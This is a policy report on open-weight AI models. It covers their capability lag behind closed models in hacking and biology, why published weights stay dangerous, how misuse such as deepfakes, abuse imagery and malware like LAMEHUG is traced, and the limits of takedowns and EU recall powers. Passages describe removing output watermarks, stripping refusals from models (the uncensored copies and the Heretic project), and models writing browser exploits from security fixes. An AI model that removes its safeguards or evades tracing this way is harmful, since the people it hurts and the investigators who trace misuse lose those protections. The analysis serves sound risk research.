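A closed window gives warning about one model, and Kimi K3's lasted only 11 days. Models whose weights are never published can give a longer warning. If one of them is the first to show a dangerous ability, some months usually pass before another company publishes an open model that can do the same things. AISI calls this interval preparation time, because defenders with access to the closed model can use it to get ready. It is also roughly how long a government has to act before anyone can download a model with that ability. If an open model is the first to show the ability, there is no preparation time.

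### AISI's measurements in cybersecurity

AISI published its first measurement of the interval in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen tasks suited a technically minded beginner, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

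At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which each model tried ten times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

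AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The narrowing is plausible, but the newer figure comes from only two open models.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Clark suspects that open models look strong on the surface but generally cope less well with unfamiliar problems. The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figure because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

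### Why estimates differ

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a later estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This does not necessarily mean the gap had widened since July.

The difference may come from the date analysts count back from, which can be the day an open model's weights came out or the current day. A lag counted from the current day grows daily until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a general score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Epoch's newsletter, *The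 Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), says the hacking estimate compares today's best open model with the closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If Barry also counted from October, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when Z.ai released it in August.

The choice of test can matter even more. The table below compares five estimates for GLM-5.2, all counted from its release. Two are from AISI, two are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and one is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

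| What the test covers | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, several tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| General ability, CAISI's own set of tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
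| Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

Estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro vary more widely. It was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but more than seven months behind in AISI's simulated network.

Well-known public tests may overstate the ability of open models, because developers can tune their models to those tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

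Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so those problems can no longer reveal much of a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of tests to compare models from different years.

How closely an open model matches a closed one can depend on which hacking test is used. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the open model GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on CyberGym. But it trailed at writing exploits, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, which evaluators also gave Kimi K3.

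Most recent estimates of the lag in general ability fall between two and six months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was further behind, trailing by 175 days when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, according to Raschka.

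People sometimes extrapolate from these figures, with poor results. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through the shrinking lag on one general index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust this forecast, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used a different index and put the lag at 93 days.

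According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason to doubt this forecast.

### The lag in biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable series of measurements for biology. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models covered biology tasks as well as hacking. On a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5%, Opus 4.8 at 79.5% and Mythos Preview at 83.0%. The gaps are modest, but a model can be good at olympiad problems without being much help to someone making a weapon.

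Closed models also passed some worrying levels long ago. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they first beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024. In late 2024 they began to write feasible instructions for laboratory experiments, some of which AISI checked in a real laboratory. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet.

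Even if open models were a full year behind in biology, they would have reached those levels by the end of 2025. The high scores of Beam and GLM-5.2 on practical knowledge of pathogens suggest that they did. The time to prepare for open models that give this kind of written help has therefore probably run out. The lag measured on written questions may not apply to help with physical laboratory work, because even leading closed models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory trial described earlier.

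### After a large jump

A measured lag covers only abilities that open models have already matched, and the newest ones may take longer to match, as AISI warns about its own estimate. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not tell from its July results whether open models would match them.

The usual method is also slow to register a jump by closed models. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on some index, and open models are 8 points, or four months, behind. The best closed score then jumps 10 points overnight. If open models keep gaining 2 points a month, they will need nine months to match the new score. For the first four of those months, the measured lag will stay at four months, because open models will still be reaching scores that closed models had passed before the jump. It will then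 climb, reaching nine months only when an open model matches the new score.

Open models came close to Mythos Preview sooner than this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues considered the two similar at building exploits. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though their test set-ups may have differed. Kimi K3 had scored 32% only weeks earlier, so open models can make sudden jumps too.

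GLM-5.3 still did worse than leading closed models on longer attacks. Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Open models that catch up quickly once will not necessarily do so again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November 2026. That was 8 points above Fable 5.1, an increase as large as the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year, and higher than expected from the earlier trend.

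A government that doesn't know how long the next lag will be should prepare for one near the short end of the range, about two months, because preparing a few months too early usually does less harm than preparing a few months too late. The government could also gain time by testing closed models before their public release, since Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models first.

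### Running costs and home computers

Renting the data-centre chips that a leading open model needs is fairly cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although each would probably get less far. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

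A person who runs a model at home doesn't need a cloud company, which might notice misuse or refuse to serve them. The best open models are too large to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Kimi K3 would need 1,400 gigabytes.

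However, smaller models catch up fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI models within a year. GLM-5.3 has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, but is much better at hacking.

If these intervals hold, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January could appear in a downloadable model between May and August, and in one that runs on a good gaming computer by the following January. The last date is the least certain for dangerous abilities, because Epoch measured general performance, and a small model that does well on short questions may still fail at a long attack.

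### Whether released weights become less dangerous

Stronger open models soon overtake older ones, and the marginal risk of an older model then falls. Most attackers have little reason to use it, so deleting every copy would achieve almost nothing. But the public is no safer, because attackers have moved to the stronger ones.

The danger falls when defences improve. An exploit for a particular flaw becomes useless once everyone has installed the fix, but a model's skill at writing exploits lasts longer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw and built successful attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could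 read files and steal saved passwords.

The published fix supplies much of the information needed for the attack, so GLM-5.3's existing weights could be used against flaws discovered after Z.ai trained the model. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner. If it doesn't, GLM-5.3 may still be useful for this attack long after better models have appeared.

Better supporting software can also make old weights more capable. AISI reported that in late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40% over the leading model with only basic software. New models with basic software had historically not matched the previous generation's best combination of model and software, but AISI's latest tests suggested that this gap was shrinking.

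Tests of how well models find software flaws provide similar evidence. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that good supporting software closed most of the gap between open models and Claude Opus. Further training also helped. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5 but matched Opus on all the tests. A model's usefulness to hackers may therefore rise for some time after release before better defences reduce it.

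Instructions for causing physical harm stay useful much longer than software exploits, because defences against a new biological virus take far longer to build than a fix for a browser. If a model can guide a trained person through a working procedure in 2026, the same copy can still do it in 2036, when many more people will own a computer able to run it. A better model published in the meantime does not make the old procedure less effective.

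Suppose a published model does a certain amount of harm in its first six months. If the danger then halves every year, the total harm will never exceed about 3.4 times that amount. If the danger doesn't fade, the total will reach 40 times that amount after 20 years. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore give much more weight to a reliable biological procedure than to a hacking skill that would do the same harm in its first six months.

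## Detecting harm from models nobody monitors

Forecasts of how long a released model will stay dangerous are useful only if someone checks them against what people do with it. A government that is waiting for evidence before it regulates needs the same information. Private copies of an open model send no logs to the developer, so police, victims and researchers have to notice the damage and trace it back to the model.

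### What a private copy leaves behind

Suppose a fraudster uses a closed model to write thousands of fake invoices. If one victim complains, the developer can search its logs for the text, find the account, see what else the customer asked for and look for others doing the same. If the fraudster runs GLM-5.2 on a private server instead, only the invoices leave the server, so the developer has no logs to search and the invoices look like any others.

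The company behind a closed model can also add a watermark or other hidden label to everything the model produces. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, people who run an open model themselves can leave out the software that adds such labels, and fine-tune or edit the weights to remove any labelling built into them.

Officials may know that fraud has increased without knowing whether AI contributed, let alone whether the model was open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

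### Sexual imagery

Sexual imagery is the best-documented misuse of open models. Many of the images circulate online, victims sometimes recognise themselves, and people share the tools on public websites where researchers can count them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share customised versions of open image models. Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. Users downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,000 such models by hand and found that 96% depicted women.

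The variants are all modified versions of downloadable models, which ties them to open weights, but it is less clear how much harm they did. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models and instead judged each one's purpose from its name, tags and description. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. One download may lead to no images or to thousands, and because people make them on their own computers, Hawkins and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily count them. Their figures also leave out models shared privately.

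The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks child sexual abuse material worldwide, counts images rather than the tools that make them. In October 2026 it announced that it had found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, which means analysts were finding such images at 2.8 times the previous year's average rate. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher figure for 2025, 4,586, which is about 1% of all the abuse images the organisation recorded that year.

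These figures show that the harm is real, but they are a poor measure of how fast it is growing. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts assessed 15,036 AI-made images and videos over 2024 and 2025, including 8,029 in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, which implies that still images fell by about a third, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Some creators also make large sets of images of the same child, so the totals do not show how many offenders or victims there are.

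The totals also don't show which models offenders used, although other evidence points to open ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change" that widened misuse, including by people without technical skills. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in December 2025 analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 custom models. The analysts also saw offenders adopt open video models as soon as these appeared in 2025, but the IWF says only that the new models "may" have contributed to the rise in videos.

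Victims usually cannot tell which tool someone used to fake a sexual image of them. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures cover images made with AI models, "nudify" apps and ordinary image editing.

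### Cyberattacks

There is less evidence about the use of open models in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, but their evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can see misuse on their own services and very little elsewhere. If the public record contains many attacks with closed models and few with open ones, that may be because nobody monitors the open ones.

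In one case from July 2025, investigators could identify the open model that attackers used. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malicious software called LAMEHUG in emails sent to government bodies. Once on a victim's computer, the program used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting information and documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The program reached the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a downloaded copy, so a hosting company could in principle have recorded or blocked the requests.

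The following month the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware it named PromptLock, which used the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. ESET had identified the model correctly but could not tell from the code who had written it or why.

Investigators could name the model in both cases because the program called it during the attack and therefore contained its name. Most attackers don't need a program that calls a model. They can ask a private model to write an exploit and then use only the exploit, which need not contain the model's name or any other reference to it. The number of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

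### Tracing a model to its source

Investigators who obtain a suspicious model can try to identify the published model it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a variant resembles its parent much more than it resembles an unrelated model. According to *Open Technical Problems*, researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone and developed statistical tests of whether two models have independent origins. Testing one pair takes little computation, but mapping the models on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods are also less reliable when a model combines several parents or learned from another model's answers, or when someone has deliberately hidden its origin.

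Developers could help by marking the weights before publishing them. They might train the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Users can't simply switch off these marks, as they can a watermark that separate software adds to the output. But evaluations suggest that current watermarks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary changes to the model, such as compression, fine-tuning or merging. Researchers also lack a standard test of how well marks survive realistic combinations of changes. *Open Technical Problems* found no mention of marking or any other tracing method in the documentation of 16 prominent open models.

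Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead an investigator when the model wrote only a small share of the material. Suppose a detector for a newer open model caught 95% of its text, as OpenAI's detector did for GPT-2, and wrongly flagged only 1% of other text. In a million documents, of which the model wrote 1,000, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged documents would come from the model, so a match would give investigators a lead but would be very weak proof that the model wrote the document.

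**Watching repositories** avoids this problem to some extent, because uploaders often describe what their models do. It can also reveal changes quickly. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its open image model Flux. A few accounts can be responsible for many uploads, and one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. But hosting sites still miss some models. Hugging Face forbids content depicting people without their consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models there that imitated real people. Strict monitoring may also push uploaders towards private forums.

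**Seized devices** can provide much fuller evidence, because the model, the user's requests and the results may all be on one disk. An examiner can compare each file's digital fingerprint with those of published weights, and an unaltered copy will match exactly. Many custom image models are small add-on files that leave the original weights unchanged, so the examiner may be able to identify the base model even if the offender has customised it.

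The add-on files and images sometimes contain further clues. According to the IWF, an add-on may preserve the captions or filenames of its training images, and a finished image may record the model and software used to make it, though offenders can remove these details. Some images are so realistic that analysts can tell they are synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened.

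Evidence from devices usually arrives late and comes only from people the police already suspect. Governments would find it more useful if police forces recorded which models they found in every relevant case and pooled the results. Offenders who get caught are not typical of all offenders, but over several years the pooled records could still show whether a new open model was spreading among offenders.

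### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Investigators can find evidence of a frequent harm even if they miss nearly every case. If people misuse a model 10,000 times a year and investigators trace 1% of those cases to it, they will have 100 confirmed cases within a year. AI-generated sexual imagery fits this pattern. Evidence of it came too late to help the first victims, but early enough to inform decisions about later image and video models.

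It did not necessarily change those decisions. Kapoor and colleagues warned about such images in early 2024, and Flux was released a few months later. By December 2024, 44.3% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai were meant to imitate real people. For frequent harms, wait-and-see regulation is therefore more likely to fail because of slow action than because of missing evidence.

A few years without a rare catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If open models created a 5% chance each year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people, the chance of five years without one would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the annual risk were only 1%, that chance would be about 95%. A government that initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely would, after five years without an attack, give the lower one a probability of only 55%. Its first clear evidence of the higher risk might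 be an attack.

Optimists can reply that failed attempts will give warning. Most people who try to make a biological weapon will probably fail, and the authorities may catch some of them. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the authorities notice a failed one. If attempts are independent, the chance that they notice a failure before the first success is

(1 − s)d / [(1 − s)d + s]

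The table gives some examples, with invented figures.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Authorities notice half of failures (d = 0.5) | Authorities notice one failure in 20 (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 5% |

This reply holds as long as attempts usually fail and the police are alert. But if a better model makes success more likely, there will be fewer failures to notice, so the warning becomes less reliable as the danger grows. The authorities also have to discover that the would-be attacker used a model, which may depend on seizing a computer before its owner wipes it.

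Records from closed models can partly make up for the lack of monitoring. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests inferring what people may be doing with open models from abuse of comparable closed services. It also recommends monitoring public variants and sharing warnings about incidents. Governments could also get early warning from closed services' logs in the months before open models catch up. If many customers of a closed service sought help making a virus, officials would have reason to worry about the next open model with similar knowledge.

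By the framework's own account, these methods "do not close the visibility gap". Careful criminals may avoid services that keep logs, and companies can overlook evidence in their own records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at first with the July 2026 breaches.

Logs are also better evidence of what people want than of what they could achieve. When a closed model refuses a request, the developer learns that someone asked but not whether a full answer would have helped. Laboratory trials with the safeguards switched off can test this. With both logs and trial results, a government could estimate how many people were trying to cause a catastrophe and how much a model without safeguards would help them, before any of them succeeded.

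## Withdrawing weights after publication

If investigators trace serious harm to an open model, the developer, the hosting sites, the copyright owner or a regulator could each try to take it off the internet. Each can close off some ways of getting or using the model, but none can delete the copies other people have already downloaded.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
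| The developer deletes its files | Downloads from the official page | Copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere |
| A hosting site removes the model | Searches and downloads on that site | Other sites, and copies on the same site under new names |
| The copyright owner sends takedown notices | Copies and download links on sites that comply | File-sharing networks and private copies |
| The developer ends a licence | Open use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Anonymous users, and all users of a model with a permissive licence |
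| A regulator demands withdrawal | Whatever the developer still controls | Copies that other people hold |

### Deletion by the developer

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then several people had saved the files, and they re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Few developers will act faster, and a government that first had to gather evidence of harm would take far longer.

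Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator made by the company Runway, disappeared from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, almost two years after its release. Its training data had included images of child sexual abuse, and offenders were using such models to make new ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month. Before the model disappeared, Hugging Face had received questions for the article about why it still offered it. Runway probably deleted the model, since Hugging Face said it had not taken it down and referred questions to Runway, which did not reply.

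By 7 September a community account had put a copy on the same site. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page once listed 3.77 million downloads for the copy, and Hugging Face later listed 2.36 million. Because a running total cannot fall, these figures must cover a recent period, probably a month. If so, downloads from the site were still roughly 40% to 60% of their earlier level, and newer image models may explain much of the drop. For an ordinary user the deletion was a small inconvenience. When aki0327, a member of Hugging Face's forum, reported that the original page had gone, another member replied with the address of the copy.

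### Removal by a hosting site

A hosting site can remove a model without the developer's agreement. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from the message board 4chan, many of them racist. His bot had already posted about 30,000 messages on the board. Hugging Face first limited access to the model and then removed it, according to The Gradient. Hugging Face's chief executive confirmed to Motherboard that the company had blocked all downloads. People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Copies survived, and *GPT-4chan*, a help page for text-generation-webui, a program that runs language models, later advised users to download the model elsewhere.

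Civitai's removals in 2025 were much larger. In May, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, the site banned models that imitate real people. By the end of 2024, people had already downloaded the celebrity models in the Oxford Internet Institute's count an average of about 430 times each. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban could not remove models stored on users' own machines or shared privately.

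Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and volunteers organised on the chat service Discord to save them. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, so users needed a separate archive site that matched the old names to the new addresses.

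These figures suggest that only about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. That is fewer than we would expect if nothing could ever be removed from the internet, as people often claim, but the figure probably overstates the ban's effect. Volunteers probably saved the popular models first, and other copies may be on sites that nobody has searched.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that advertised uses the major sites prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. One archive site, which publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 such models. Of these, 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. The study does not show how many other banned models the archive failed to save, so a survival rate cannot be calculated.

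Many of the archive's entries link to files stored on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could remove a large share of them by acting against a few hundred users. Wang and colleagues also recommend that hosting sites share the digital fingerprints of models they ban, so that each site can block an identical file when someone uploads it.

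Fingerprints are less useful for language models because people often compress the models to run on home computers, which changes the file. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place. But three accounts had made 52% of the copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A site can therefore remove many more copies by targeting the accounts that upload the most than by deleting models individually.

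### Copyright notices and licences

Copyright gives a developer some power over other people's websites. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within weeks, someone posted a download link on 4chan and copies spread by torrent, according to CyberScoop. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no company holds a central copy to delete.

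On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. Meta (2023) stated that all or most of the repository's forks also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice did not affect the torrents. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Nobody knows how many people had copies by then.

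In a similar case in 2026, Heretic, a project whose software removes refusals from open models, received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and deleted every modified Llama model it controlled. It also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and began looking for ways to keep its other models available without depending on any one company. These details come from Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's own announcement, so they are less certain than the record of the LLaMA notice.

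Copyright does little to help a developer withdraw weights that it has already given everyone permission to copy. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so it would have almost no basis for a takedown notice. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because they come from an automated training process rather than directly from a human author.

A stricter licence leaves the developer more options. Under the licences for its later Llama models, Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta first has to discover the breach and find someone it can sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of alleged Chinese military use of Llama models, which the licence explicitly forbids.

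Licences have more force against large hosting companies, which are easy to find and have money to lose. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to models and have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Moonshot could write a right of withdrawal into those agreements, which would let it make the biggest services stop offering K3 if it later decided the model was too dangerous. Smaller services could still offer it. Z.ai gave up any such option for GLM-5.2.

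Hosting sites sometimes enforce licences themselves, but inconsistently. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, partly because political use broke the terms of the software behind it. The site kept similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

### Recall in law

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, a category that covers large language models, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply.

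The EU AI Act doesn't define recalling a model. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover only AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it, after deployers have received it. Withdrawing a system means taking any measure aiming to stop it from being supplied further down the supply chain.

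If the Commission applies the same definitions to models, a provider of open weights could probably comply without removing many copies, because both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do rather than whether it succeeds. The recall definition also concerns systems that deployers have received, and the Act does not count someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A volunteer who re-uploads the weights for free may fall outside the withdrawal definition too, because the Act defines supplying the market as supplying something "in the course of a commercial activity".

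If the Commission asked Z.ai to recall GLM-5.2, Z.ai could delete its download pages, close its own service to Europeans, ask Hugging Face and the commercial providers to stop offering the model, and warn the business users it knew about. It could also publish a safer replacement. It could not disable copies that people had already downloaded. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so it would not give the Commission direct power over a host or user who ignored Z.ai's request. Many European companies would probably drop the model anyway, because their lawyers and customers would object to a recalled product.

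The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. Its AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August by sending requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI could comply fully for its closed models, much as Anthropic did when it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

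Staffing could slow the Commission down. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but does not strictly require one before a recall. In practice, officials would want strong evidence before taking the most drastic step available to them, and people would keep copying an open model while officials gathered that evidence.

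The article's most useful provision for open weights may be the one on binding commitments. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding. For instance, a developer whose open model had caused alarm might promise to keep its next model closed until outside experts had tested it. The promise would not affect the copies already released, but the Commission could enforce it.

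California's legislature faced the same difficulty with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Supporters of open models feared that this requirement would make it impossible to publish weights. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

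Under that wording, a developer that had published its weights could have met the shutdown duty by being able to switch off its own servers. The limit was sensible, since a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on open weights. But it also meant the shutdown clause offered almost no protection once a model was public. Any protection would have had to come from the bill's other requirements, such as safety precautions before release.

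### What friction achieves

The better argument for takedowns is that they make a model harder to obtain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that a model can become much less accessible when its developer stops offering it. Someone who is merely curious may give up if the model is no longer the first search result.

404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the 2025 ban would seriously hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". The disguised names on Hugging Face make that plausible, because people who used to type a celebrity's name into Civitai now have to know that an archive exists. But nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer images after the ban. Civitai's clean-up was also incomplete. Old requests for deepfakes, and the responses to them, were still on the site in early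 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*.

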